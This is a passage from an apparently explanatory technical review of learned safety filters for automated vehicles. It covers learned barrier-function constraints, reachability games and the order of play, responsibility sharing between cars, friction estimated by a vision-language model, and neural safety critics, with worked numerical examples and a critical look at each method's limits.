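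Very steep slopes would thus be uninformative, because they would fit any recording. The fitting procedure penalises recorded actions that break the inequality and recorded states that lie outside the safe set, and it adds weaker penalties that favour a tight fit and shallow slopes. The weaker penalties level off so that cars that are far apart and moving further apart don't dominate the result. All these penalties are soft, so the method can treat a few recorded actions as noise or outliers and leave them outside the fitted set. In a trial with a simulated car whose true behaviour was known, most of the shapes that Leung and colleagues tried for α came close to that behaviour, but a cubic curve did not.

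The highway data came from a traffic-weaving scenario, in which cars change lanes across each other's paths. A car can't observe another driver's pedal and steering inputs, so a neural network first predicted a distribution over the other car's actions from its last ten time steps. The fitting procedure then used the most dangerous action within three standard deviations of the mean. The method needs no recorded crashes, which are rare and can't be staged in large numbers.

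The learned limits depend on whose driving supplies the data. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) finds that a constraint inferred from demonstrations approximates the set of states from which failure has become unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. That set depends on the vehicle, and the experiments compared an agile car model with a less agile one. By the same logic, a limit learned from passenger cars would reflect their steering and brakes, and there is little reason to expect it to suit lorries.

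### Why the order of play matters

The last step is to solve the game with the learned inequality as a constraint. Because this constraint involves both cars' actions at once, it changes which car has the advantage.

Suppose two cars are travelling in one lane at equal speed, 4 m apart, with both slopes at 1 per second and distance again in place of b. The inequality then requires the leader's acceleration minus the follower's to be at least −4 m/s², and whichever car chooses second has to satisfy it. In the standard game the follower, which carries the filter, chooses first. If it holds its speed, the leader may not brake harder than 4 m/s², whatever is happening on the road ahead. If the leader chooses first, it may brake at 8 m/s², and the follower must then brake at 4 m/s² or more.

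Keeping the usual order would therefore build in the assumption that other drivers always make way. Leung and colleagues reversed it, so that the other driver moves first and may choose any action that leaves the car at least one permitted reply. They also proved that the reversal never makes the filter less cautious. Write q for the rate at which the margin changes. When the rule and q are both linear in the two actions,

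max_{u_A} min_{u_B} q ≥ min_{u_B} max_{u_A} q,

where the player who moves second must obey the rule and the first must leave a permitted reply. The right-hand side is the reversed game, and it gives the smaller margin.

The proof has three steps. First, freeing the other driver from the rule, while still requiring that some permitted reply exists, can only lower the left-hand side of the inequality. Second, because both sets of actions are now fixed, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the order of the players' moves to be swapped without changing the value. Third, imposing the rule on the car can only lower the value again. Without a shared rule, the inequality is reversed, because the player who moves second benefits from knowing the first player's choice.

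The reversed game makes the automated car solely responsible for satisfying the rule. Leung and colleagues left a fairer division of responsibility to later research.

### How much the learned limit changes

Leung and colleagues computed the safe set under four assumptions about the other driver, using a two-second horizon, speeds of 15 to 30 m/s and headings up to 72° to either side. They counted grid points, so the percentages are shares of the volume of state space. Worst-case analysis classified 10.92% of it as unsafe. The learned model classified 1.30 percentage points of that as safe, or about 12% of the worst-case unsafe set. Another 0.15% of the state space was safe under worst-case analysis but unsafe under the learned model, possibly because the learned rule also restricts the car's own evasive actions.

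A braking model, in which both cars brake as hard as they can without steering, accepted 1.52% of all states that worst-case analysis rejected, and rejected 2.52% of all states that worst-case analysis accepted. For a constant-velocity model, the figures were 1.49% and 2.79%. Leung and colleagues' conference poster describes a fixed braking policy as over-optimistic, but by volume the policy is also too strict, classifying 11.92% of states as unsafe in total. Because the braking model doesn't allow steering, it rejects states in which a small swerve would avoid a collision.

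The gain of 1.30 points in volume may understate the effect on driving, because the grid gives a car at 70° to its lane the same weight as one driving straight, though the first hardly ever occurs on a motorway. Much of the difference lay beside the car, where the learned unsafe set was considerably narrower than the worst-case one. The worst-case set would class cars in adjacent lanes as a danger simply for being there, so the learned set could remove a large share of unnecessary interventions on a busy motorway. But volume alone doesn't show whether the 1.30 points are needless caution removed or false-safe errors added, which depends on what drivers in those states might really do.

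All four percentages describe safety for two seconds, and a longer horizon would enlarge the worst-case unsafe set. At 25 m/s, the gap between the leader and follower in the earlier example shrinks by only 4 m in two seconds of full braking, but by 13 m before both have stopped. A follower 10 m behind would therefore count as safe in a two-second game, even though it will hit a leader that brakes to a standstill if the follower stays in its lane.

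### Why a collision-free recording can't show that a filter catches danger

Leung and colleagues also ran the four models on NGSIM, a set of trajectories recorded on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles. The recordings contain no collisions, so the researchers expected every state to be classified as safe. Nearly all were. The lowest value was −0.38 for worst-case analysis and −0.37 for the learned model, so each classified at least one state as unsafe. The braking model's lowest value was +0.13, so it classified every state as safe.

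By this measure the braking model is the best of the four, but a filter that accepts everything would score just as well, because a recording without danger can reveal only unnecessary alarms. To measure false-safe errors, a tester has to count how many known unsafe states the filter accepts. Even the alarms are ambiguous, because an unsafe state does not always lead to a crash. If a driver tailgates and the car ahead happens not to brake, the recording shows no crash. Leung and colleagues drew only loose conclusions from the values and read the braking model's high scores as a sign of over-optimism.

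Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2025), two of whom (Sushant Veer and Marco Pavone) had worked on the 2022 method, faced the same problem in *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors*. They created their own dangerous scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. They found places where two cars' paths crossed and altered the automated car's trajectory so that both cars arrived at the same moment.

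Their monitor replaces the learned set of actions with a learned set of future positions. A neural network predicts several possible paths for another car, each with its own uncertainty, and an optimisation finds a small group of ellipses that together contain a chosen share of the probability. Conformal prediction then enlarges the ellipses until they contain the true position in about 95% of held-out cases. In Singapore, where the network had been trained, the 99% ellipses contained the true position only 55% of the time before enlargement, and a monitor based on them missed a third of the dangerous plans. With the enlarged ellipses, the monitor missed 3.0% of dangerous plans and raised false alarms on 8.6% of safe ones. Worst-case reachable sets missed no dangerous plans but flagged 43.7% of safe ones. In Boston, where the network had not been trained, the monitor with enlarged ellipses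 missed 13.0% of dangerous plans.

These figures are much more informative than any a collision-free recording can give, but the percentages are consistent with as few as 33 dangerous scenes in Singapore and 54 in Boston. With so few scenes, a single miss would change the rate by two or three percentage points. Chakraborty and colleagues also changed only the automated car's path and left the other driver's behaviour as recorded, so the test includes bad plans by the car but no extreme behaviour by anyone else.

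### When a driver exceeds the learned limit

Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the assurance no longer holds if a driver acts outside the learned set, and they suggest adding a separate detector for unusual events. The risk is easy to calculate for a single learned limit in the RSS formula.

In the earlier example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, and the safe distance is 66 m behind a leader that can brake at 8 m/s². If recorded data suggest that lead cars brake at no more than 6 m/s², the leader's assumed stopping distance rises from 56.25 to 75 m, and the safe distance falls to 31.5 + 90.75 − 75 = 47.25 m. The filter then permits a gap more than a quarter shorter, which saves a good deal of road space in dense traffic.

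Suppose one leader does brake at 8 m/s². In the worst case, where the follower accelerates throughout its response time, it needs 66 m but has only 47.25 m. It is 18.75 m short and hits the stationary leader at √(2 × 6 × 18.75) = 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. If the follower held its speed during the response time instead, it would be 1.5 m short and would hit the leader at about 4 m/s.

More data of the same kind may not reveal that a learned limit is wrong. Certad and colleagues found only gentle braking in their 328 campus encounters with a vehicle ahead. Even if those encounters were independent, harder braking could still occur in almost one encounter in 100, at 95% confidence. The researchers had only three encounters with pedestrians walking ahead of a car, and they warn that the resulting bound may not be representative.

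The high-order CBF adds a subtler problem, because its limit on the other driver depends on how close the two cars are. In the in-lane version, with slopes of 1 per second and a follower that can brake at 6 m/s², the rule allows the leader to brake at up to 16 m/s² when the follower is 20 m behind and closing at 5 m/s. That is more than any ordinary car can manage. At 5 m and the same closing speed, the rule allows only 1 m/s². The game thus assumes that drivers brake more gently when someone is close behind them. This may well be true of most recorded driving, but a driver who sees a child run into the road will brake fully without checking the mirror, and a close follower is least able to cope.

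### Learning the limits during the drive

The 2022 study compared safe sets and scored recordings, but it did not test the resulting filter on a driving car, even in simulation. It also used the same learned slopes for every driver. Later work has tried to fit the limits more closely to individual drivers.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that estimates a separate set of possible accelerations for each nearby driver while the car is moving. In the paper's simulations, the set starts deliberately too small, at ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. Whenever a measured acceleration falls outside the set, the planner enlarges it just enough to include that acceleration. The set never shrinks, so once a driver has swerved, the planner continues to allow for another swerve. The planner uses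 the set to compute where the driver could be over the next four seconds, and it always keeps a contingency trajectory that avoids that whole region. The car's preferred trajectory needs to avoid only the driver's predicted path, but its first few steps must match those of the contingency trajectory.

On highway cut-ins from NGSIM, this planner had no collisions and averaged 19.3 m/s. A version that assumed accelerations of up to 3 m/s² from the start also had no collisions but averaged 15.8 m/s, and a version that relied on constant-velocity predictions collided in 27% of runs. The faster speed of this planner came with smaller gaps, with a closest approach of 1.5 m compared with 6.5 m for the 3 m/s² version. Even 3 m/s² is well below the 8 m/s² of an emergency stop.

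The safety theorems hold only while drivers stay inside their learned sets and those sets stay unchanged for at least a full planning horizon. An emergency stop breaks these conditions, usually when the driver has never braked hard before. The planner enlarges the set one time step later, but by then the car has only the gap that the smaller set allowed. Including the worst-case actions in the initial set would restore the stronger guarantee but lose the speed advantage.

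Other recent filters still rely on limits set by hand. In *DualShield*, the automated car may turn at up to 60° per second and other drivers at only 10° per second. The filter prevented every collision in 100 simulated U-turns, even when aggressive drivers accelerated at their maximum rate to close the gap the car needed. That maximum was 1 m/s² in a quarter-scale simulation, which the value function already allowed for. The test confirms that the filter works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether real drivers would stay within those limits.

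Limits can also vary with conditions instead of drivers. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues had suggested making the game depend on visibility and grip, so that fog or ice would change the safe set, and *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) pursues a value function that depends on context. *CARVE* (2026) avoids predicting the other driver's response. When a filter rejects a manoeuvre, CARVE searches for the smallest bounded action, by either party, that would make the manoeuvre acceptable, and checks whether right-of-way rules allow the car to rely on that action. In replays of recorded traffic, it recovered most of the manoeuvres that a filter had wrongly rejected and human drivers had resolved. In a stress test, it still rejected the unsafe cases.

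## Learning distance parameters and shares of responsibility

A filter can keep a hand-written formula and learn only one or two of its parameters. Road friction is an obvious candidate, because no fixed braking rate suits both ice and dry asphalt. The filter could also learn how to divide responsibility for avoiding a crash between two cars on a collision course, which RSS does by fixed rules.

### Reading the road surface from a camera

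*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a car's safety limits with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text. Every two seconds, the model labels the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), the time of day and the artificial lighting from the front-camera image. The method uses labels because such models are less reliable at predicting precise numbers. A fixed table then converts the surface label into a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2, and the other labels into a visibility score o between 0 and 1.

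These two numbers determine which actions the car may take. The first constraint is

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration along the car, a_y the acceleration across it, and g is 9.81 m/s². Braking and cornering therefore share one supply of grip, whereas RSS treats them as independent. The second constraint is the RSS following distance, with the car's own braking rate b_ego set to μg or the limit of its brakes, whichever is lower. Poor visibility adds a further (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^p metres, where v is the speed and d₀, τ and p are constants. The third constraint keeps the car's sideways drift within its lane.

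A controller plans a short stretch of driving 20 times a second and keeps every planned step within the constraints. It also slows down before bends when μ is low. The vision-language model takes 1.18 seconds per image, so it runs separately, and the controller uses its latest labels.

Suppose one car follows another in good visibility, both travelling at 20 m/s. The following car has a response time of 1 s, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and brakes that can reach 6 m/s², while the leader may brake at 8 m/s². The required gap is 41 m on a dry road, 64 m on a wet one and 131 m on snow.

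Yang and colleagues trained and tested VLM-CASE in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.4% of test images and got all four labels right in 98.3%. VLM-CASE completed all 54 runs of the hardest driving test, in which the car ahead braked to a stop. The same controller with its settings fixed for a dry road and clear daylight completed all 18 dry runs, 17 of 18 on a wet road at night and 9 of 18 on snow. With no car ahead, the fixed version stayed in its lane in only 6 of 18 snow runs, while VLM-CASE did so in all 18, at an average of 44 km/h.

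In the braking test, adapting friction alone prevented every failure on snow but not the one on the wet road. Adapting visibility alone did not prevent the failures on snow, but it prevented the one on the wet road because it lengthened the gap, which let the car brake gently in the rain and keep enough grip for steering.

### When the model reads a wet road as dry

The frozen controller also shows what happens if the vision-language model mistakes snow or a wet road for dry asphalt. The car lost its line or left its lane, but did not hit the car ahead. The formula helps explain why, because it lowers the following car's braking rate on a slippery road but still allows for a leader with dry-road grip. In the 20 m/s example, misreading a wet road as dry leaves a gap 23 m shorter than the formula requires. But if the leader can also brake at only 3.9 m/s², 38 m is enough, and the car has 41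 m. The shortfall matters when the leader has better grip or the obstacle is already stationary.

Bends offer no such margin. With a radius of 100 m, the maximum speed is 28 m/s at a friction coefficient of 0.8, 20 m/s at 0.4 and 14 m/s at 0.2. A controller that mistakes a wet road (0.4) for a dry one (0.8) could enter the bend at 100 km/h when the tyres can grip only up to about 71 km/h.

At one image every two seconds, an error rate of 0.6% would also produce about ten wrong surface labels an hour if it held on the road. A change in the surface can take up to 3.2 seconds to reach the controller, and a car at 20 m/s travels 64 m in that time, although the camera does look ahead. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and every surface in them had a label.

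VLM-CASE relaxes the RSS assumptions that friction is known and motion is separable. It still assumes a fixed response time, a fixed limit on the lead vehicle's braking, and correct measurements of the gap and speeds.

### Using RSS distances to forecast traffic

*SafeCast* (Liao, Kong and colleagues, 2025) estimates different RSS quantities and uses them to predict where a vehicle will be over the next few seconds, rather than to filter its actions. It calculates RSS distances between vehicles and feeds them to a neural network along with the vehicles' positions and speeds. The response time stays fixed, at 0.8 seconds on highways, but the limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement come from the vehicles' past trajectories.

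On the NGSIM highway recordings, SafeCast's typical error when predicting five seconds ahead was 2.89 m, versus 3.40 m for the best earlier model in the comparison. Removing the part of the network that processes RSS distances between vehicles raised the error to 3.02 m, so those distances account for a modest part of the improvement.

SafeCast relaxes the assumption that one set of acceleration and braking limits suits everyone, while keeping the RSS formulas. A wrong limit makes its forecast less accurate but doesn't directly shorten anyone's following distance. The same estimate would be much riskier in a filter, because the three seconds of past motion that SafeCast uses will rarely include hard braking. The estimates also leave out road surface and weather, which Liao and colleagues plan to add.

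### Splitting one constraint between two cars

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when another car merges 16 m ahead at 13 m/s. The gap closes at w = 12 m/s. If the automated car brakes at b = 6 m/s² until the speeds match, it uses up w²/(2b) = 12 m of the gap, which leaves a safety margin h of 4 m. Let β be the automated car's braking and a the merging car's acceleration. The margin then changes at the rate

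dh/dt = −w + (w/b)(β + a).

The CBF inequality dh/dt ≥ −h, with a rate constant of 1 per second, becomes

β + a ≥ b(1 − h/w) = 4 m/s².

The two cars must therefore contribute 4 m/s² between them, but the inequality doesn't determine how they divide it. In a 50/50 split, the automated car brakes at 2 m/s² and the merging car accelerates at 2 m/s². In an 80/20 split, they contribute 3.2 and 0.8 m/s², respectively.

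The choice matters if the merging driver does nothing. The last column below covers the case where the merging car holds its speed while the filter keeps recalculating the constraint and supplying the same share of it.

| Automated car's share | Its initial braking | Acceleration left to the merging driver | Result if the merging driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² | Collision at a relative speed of 9.8 m/s (35 km/h) |
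| 50% | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | Collision at 6.4 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 80% | 3.2 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | Collision at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) |
| 100% | 4.0 m/s² | None | No collision |

The car could brake at up to 6 m/s², enough to prevent all three collisions, but the filter didn't apply full braking in time because it assumed the other driver would help avoid them. This assumption is stronger than the one RSS makes about a leader in the same lane, because it requires the other driver to act.

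### Learning the split from human driving

In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) start from an even split and add a learned correction γ for each car. In the merging example, each m/s² of braking or acceleration improves dh/dt by w/b = 2 m/s, so the two conditions are

2β ≥ 4 + γ₁ and 2a ≥ 4 + γ₂.

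Corrections of γ₁ = 2.4 and γ₂ = −2.4 give the 80/20 split. Adding the conditions recovers the joint constraint as long as γ₁ + γ₂ is not negative. The safety theorem follows: if every car meets its own condition and the corrections never sum to less than zero, the cars stay in the safe set. Like the no-collision theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, this theorem requires every car to comply.

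A neural network calculates γ from an image of the road layout and the cars' relative positions and speeds. Cosner and colleagues trained it on human driving in Boston, penalising corrections that the recorded actions violated. A driver may brake out of duty or just to slow down, so this penalty alone can't determine γ. Training therefore also favours the largest responsibilities the recorded actions allow. The network learned that a following car bears more responsibility than the car ahead, and that a car waiting at a junction must not interfere with one already crossing.

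The researchers tested the filter in 120 simulated scenarios of ten seconds each, with a planner they made reckless by adding 1 m/s² to its acceleration. Safety violations occurred in one scenario (0.83%) with the learned split of responsibility and three (2.5%) with an even split. The cars covered almost the same distance with both splits. The difference of two scenarios is encouraging but could easily be due to chance.

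The theorem's conditions also don't always hold in practice. Training penalises corrections that add up to less than zero but doesn't rule them out. The theorem requires compliance with the learned conditions, but human driving in the validation data violated them 9.5% of the time, and the theorem gives no assurance during those violations. The training data also left out pairs of vehicles whose headings differed by more than 100°, which excludes oncoming traffic.

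The responsibility-aware CBF relaxes the fixed RSS rules about who must respond, but it still assumes that other drivers will take their share of responsibility. If it estimates that share wrongly and a driver doesn't yield, the result is the kind of collision shown in the table.

### When either driver might yield

A single learned split works badly when similar encounters end differently. Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, studied pairs of people swapping lanes in a driving simulator. They assumed that each driver has a desired action and departs from it only as far as safety requires. Their model finds the two actions that minimise

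γ₁(departure of driver 1)² + γ₂(departure of driver 2)²

subject to the joint constraint. Here a larger γ means less responsibility, the reverse of the 2023 definition, because it makes departing from the desired action more costly. If both drivers in the merging example would like to hold their speed, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the 80/20 split.

The model learned that slower drivers tended to yield to faster ones. When the cars started side by side at equal speed, either driver might go first, and the model learned a constant 50/50 split, which poorly describes encounters in which one driver yields and the other goes.

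*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) replaces the single split of responsibility with a probability distribution over splits. Its network, a conditional variational autoencoder, encodes the recent motion of up to six vehicles as a distribution over hidden variables. The network converts a random draw from this distribution into a set of weights, which the optimisation turns into predicted actions. Repeated draws give different splits. Recordings don't show the true weights, so training compares the predicted actions with what the drivers did. In a synthetic test where the weights were 0.8 and 0.2 half the time and reversed otherwise, the network recovered both possibilities.

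The real-world test used five minutes of drone video from one intersection. In one encounter, the model at first predicted that an arriving car was likely to either speed up or slow down. As the car approached, the predictions shifted towards it yielding to a car that had arrived earlier. Predictions one second ahead were off by more than a metre in 9 to 10% of cases, depending on how the researchers restricted the weights. A network that predicted the actions directly was off by that much in only 1.3% of cases, so using interpretable weights reduced accuracy somewhat.

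A filter would have to use such a distribution cautiously. Suppose the merging driver is equally likely to contribute 3.2 or 0.8 of the 4 m/s² needed. A filter that relied on the average contribution of 2 m/s² would brake at 2 m/s² and fall 1.2 m/s² short half the time. To cover both cases, it would have to brake at 3.2 m/s², which would still be too little if the driver contributed nothing.

Neither version by Remy and colleagues is a guaranteed filter, because both allow the predicted actions to violate the safety constraint with a penalty. This is reasonable for describing human behaviour but unsuitable for a proof. The 2026 model also took about 0.46 seconds per prediction, several times longer than a typical control step. Like the 2023 method, both versions relax the fixed assignment of responsibility but keep a hand-written safety constraint.

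### Do hard limits restore the guarantee?

One safeguard is to clamp a learned value by forcing it into a range set in advance. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model supplies an initial friction estimate, which must be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The table in VLM-CASE has a similar effect. Such limits rule out absurd values, but a model can still output 0.9 for an icy road.

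A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model being right has to hold for the least cautious value in the range. With friction clamped between 0.2 and 0.8, the filter therefore guarantees no more than one fixed at 0.8. Lowering the upper limit to 0.4 would protect the car on wet roads, but in the 20 m/s example it would also require a 64 m gap on dry roads, where 41 m is enough. With cars 5 m long, a lane would then carry about 1,000 cars an hour instead of 1,600. Even the lowest value in VLM-CASE is too high for some ice, since the iciest band in Koopman and colleagues' calculations covers braking at only 0.05 to 0.1 g. They warn that choosing "worst" values that are only probably correct "simply buries the problem".

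A limit is most useful when the learned part can only add caution. The visibility term in VLM-CASE, for example, can lengthen the RSS distance but never shorten it, so the ordinary RSS distance remains if the model mistakes fog for clear weather. Friction could work similarly if other evidence set the upper limit. Koopman and colleagues suggest preparing for ice whenever temperatures are freezing and there has been recent rain or snow, even if no ice is visible. The camera-based estimate could then lower the friction value further but not raise it. The guarantee would depend on the weather data instead of the neural network, but roads would carry less traffic on cold days even when they were dry.

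A hard limit on the learned shares of responsibility can fully satisfy one of the theorem's two conditions. Remy and colleagues built their 2024 network so that the two drivers' weights always add up to one. A similar construction could make the corrections in the 2023 filter cancel exactly, without reducing efficiency. The other condition is that human drivers do their share, and no limit on a network's output can enforce that. In the merging example, a minimum share of 80% for the automated car would reduce the collision speed to 9 km/h. Only a share of 100% would prevent the collision, and even then only if the merging driver holds speed rather than braking.

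Cosner and colleagues also simulated a worst-case filter, the most cautious setting. Its cars covered 6% less distance than those with the learned split and spent 1.5% of the time off the road, compared with 0.5%. Both filters had a safety violation rate of 0.83%. All the filters in the test could relax their constraint when no available action satisfied it, so even the worst-case filter could not absolutely guarantee safety.

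## Neural networks that estimate the safe set

In the filters described so far, an engineer writes the safety formula or a computer solves the reachability game on a grid, and learning supplies only some of the inputs. A neural network can also replace the grid. It receives the state, or sensor data that partly reveal the state, and estimates the value function, which gives the smallest future safety margin. The filter then uses this estimate as it would a value from the grid.

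### Why grids run out

A grid solver stores one value for every combination of state variables. If position, heading and speed describe each car, two cars on an open surface need five variables, because only their relative position and heading matter. Each additional car adds four. The table is based on 50 grid points per variable and four bytes per value.

| Cars | State variables | Grid points | Memory |
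|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 310 million | 1.25 GB |
| 3 | 9 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 7.8 million GB |
| 4 | 13 | 1.2 × 10²² | 49 trillion GB |

Camera images have far too many variables for a grid. A greyscale image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables, and even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10¹²³³ possible images. Solving the game also requires a formula for how the state changes, and nobody can write one for the next camera image, which may show objects that are not yet in view.

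One shortcut is to solve a two-vehicle game for each neighbour and take the smallest value, but this can rate an unsafe state as safe. Suppose a lorry has stopped ahead, too close for the car to brake in time, another car is alongside on the left, and there is no room on the right. Swerving left would avoid the lorry and staying in lane would avoid the other car, so both games return a positive value, although no single manoeuvre avoids both vehicles.

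*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) tested this shortcut on a simulated car among round obstacles, using accurate values for each obstacle on its own. The shortcut accepted unsafe states in every setting with more than one obstacle. In dead ends, 1.3% of the drives that began in accepted states ended in a collision. RSS can check cars in pairs because a car that obeys the lowest of several acceleration limits obeys them all, but a car can't swerve in opposite directions at once.

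### Three steps of the recursion

In discrete time, and with no other driver to consider, the value function satisfies

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a V(f(s, a))}.

Here h(s) is the safety margin in state s, a is an action, and f(s, a) is the next state. The value is the smaller of the present margin and the best value the car can reach one step later. A computer can solve the equation by starting with V₀ = h and repeatedly inserting the latest estimate into the right-hand side.

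In this example, a car is travelling at 18 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 25 m ahead. In each one-second step, it either holds its speed or brakes at 6 m/s². The margin h is the gap between the car and the obstacle, and a negative gap means the car has hit the obstacle.

- **Step 1.** Braking leaves the car 10 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s, and holding its speed leaves it 7 m away at 18 m/s. So V₁ = min{25, max(10, 7)} = 10.
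- **Step 2.** If the car braked first, braking again leaves 1 m at 6 m/s. If it held its speed first, the best it can reach is −8 m. So V₂ = min{25, max(1, −8)} = 1.
- **Step 3.** A car 1 m away at 6 m/s needs another 3 m to stop, which gives −2 m. The other branch has fallen to −17 m. So V₃ = min{25, max(−2, −17)} = −2.

The state still looked safe after two steps. A fourth step changes nothing, because the braking car has already stopped. The result agrees with the stopping distance of 18²/(2 × 6) = 27 m, which is 2 m more than the distance available.

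### Fitting the equation without a grid

DeepReach, a method that Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to satisfy the HJ equation at randomly drawn points. It needs no examples of correct values. At each point, the computer works out the slopes of the network's output and from them the residual

r = ∂V/∂τ − max_a min_d ∇V · f(s, a, d),

where τ is the look-ahead time, d is the opponent's action or a disturbance, and f is now the rate of change of the state. The first term is the rate at which the value changes as the game gets longer, and the second is the rate that best play by both sides would produce. In an exact solution, the two are equal wherever the smallest margin lies in the future, and V equals h wherever the smallest margin is the present one. The training loss is the average size of max{r, V − h}.

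*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) applied DeepReach to a quadrotor with 13 state variables, using a network with three layers of 512 neurons and 65,000 random points per training step. A grid with 50 points per variable would have needed 10²² values. However, DeepReach still requires the equations of motion, and a small average residual does not rule out a large error at a particular state.

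### Learning a safety critic from experience

Reinforcement learning can do without the equations of motion. It learns a safety critic, a network Q(s, a) that estimates the smallest future margin if the car takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(s, a) = min{h(s), max_a′ Q(f(s, a), a′)}.

This update uses only a state, an action, the margin and the next state, which a simulator can supply even if its equations are unknown. A second network learns to choose the action with the highest Q, which becomes the fallback manoeuvre.

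In practice, researchers add a discount factor γ slightly below 1 and train towards (1 − γ)h + γ min{h, max Q}. Discounting makes the updates converge, but it mixes the present margin into the value, which makes it too high. In the toy example, γ = 0.9 changes the value at 25 m from −2 to +2, so a filter using this value would accept a state from which the car can't stop. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

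In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated a reachability value from recordings of real cars in extreme driving. Their safety measure covers the distance to obstacles and the stability of the chassis, since a swerve that clears an obstacle can still spin the car. They used the value to train a driving policy rather than to check its actions on the road, so it doesn't give the protection of a separate filter.

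### Training against an adversary

If another driver or a disturbance can make things worse, the recursion becomes

V(s) = min{h(s), max_a min_d V(f(s, a, d))}.

One network learns actions that raise the value while another learns disturbances that lower it. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a filter this way for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. Under the learned disturbances, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with a filter that made gradual corrections, in 38% of trials with a filter that switched to the fallback at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter.

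The result shows that the method scales, but a trained adversary does not necessarily produce the worst case. If it fails to find a damaging disturbance in some situations, the value function is too high there. In traffic, training against an adversary can also make the filter too cautious, as the worst-case HJ game does.

### A racing filter tested with 83 drivers

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) built a filter for human drivers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator. Its critic takes 133 numbers as input, including the car's speed, tyre slip, distances to the track edges, recent control inputs and the position of the nearest opponent. The margin is the smaller of the distances to the track edge and to that opponent.

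The simulator starts every run with a stationary car, from which a critic learns little about danger. The researchers therefore let another driving policy bring the car up to speed, then tried to put it in danger with random actions, full throttle or the actions the critic rated worst. Training took over three weeks on one computer and used 12.8 million recorded steps, or about five days of driving at the simulator's 30 steps per second.

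While driving, the filter returns the action closest to the driver's command that satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ 0.7 V(s).

This is the control barrier function (CBF) condition in discrete time. A single step may reduce the remaining margin by at most 30%, and the filter can check this condition without predicting the next state from a vehicle model.

In the study, 83 people drove a BMW racing car around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in an assigned group, and another five without help. In the middle session, 29 had the new filter, 29 had a filter that used the same critic but took over completely once the value reached zero, and 25 had no filter. The researchers told all participants that they might receive AI assistance, to account for any placebo effect.

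Drivers with the new filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The new filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter, but its average change to the driver's input was smaller (0.184 compared with 0.305, on controls that range from −1 to 1). Drivers with the new filter felt more in control than those with the switching filter, and were more satisfied than either of the other groups.

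The evidence on collisions is weaker. Neither filter reduced them by a statistically significant amount, and the two didn't differ significantly in overall safety. Oh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they had treated opponents as part of the surroundings and not as adversaries, partly because they couldn't control opponents in the simulator and partly because worst-case opponents would make overtaking impossible. Second, many participants tried to overtake in odd places and ran off the track before they could hit anyone.

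The filter was trained and tested on the same circuit, in ideal weather and without tyre wear. Assisted drivers also became slightly slower than the unassisted group once the help ended. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but the difference was not significant either.

### One network for many tracks and road surfaces

A filter trained for one circuit and one level of grip would need retraining for every road. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* instead uses a single network that takes the context as input, along with the state of an eight-variable vehicle model. The context consists of the track edges for the next 254 m as seen from the car, the friction coefficient, and the strength of the disturbance to guard against. In the network's 12-second training game, an adversary disturbs the car's rotation and sideways motion.

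In simulation, the researchers tested the network on 11 tracks that were not in its training data, with 30 runs per condition. A deliberately poor controller left the track in every run without the filter and in none with it. The filter intervened in 74.2% of control steps, compared with 74.1% for networks trained specifically for each test track, and average speed was only 0.09 m/s lower.

These results assume that the filter receives the correct friction coefficient. An error of 0.1 did no harm, but at a true value of 0.92, an error of 0.2 in either direction made the car leave the track in about 40% of runs, and an error of 0.3 did so in about 90%. On a more slippery surface with a true value of 0.72, overestimating friction by 0.2 led to failure in 73% of runs, and underestimating it by 0.2 led to failure in 17%. Even an underestimate can be dangerous, because the filter then issues commands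 suited to a car that responds differently. The friction values in VLM-CASE are at least 0.2 apart, so mistaking one road surface for another would produce a larger error than the 0.1 that was harmless here.

The team also put the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry test area and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked corridor. The filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time, often steering the opposite way near the edge, and the car stayed inside the corridor in every session. Peak accelerations came close to 1 g. The car still stayed inside when the team gave the filter friction values between 0.80 and 1.00 on a surface they had measured at 0.92, but they didn't try the larger errors that had caused failures in simulation.

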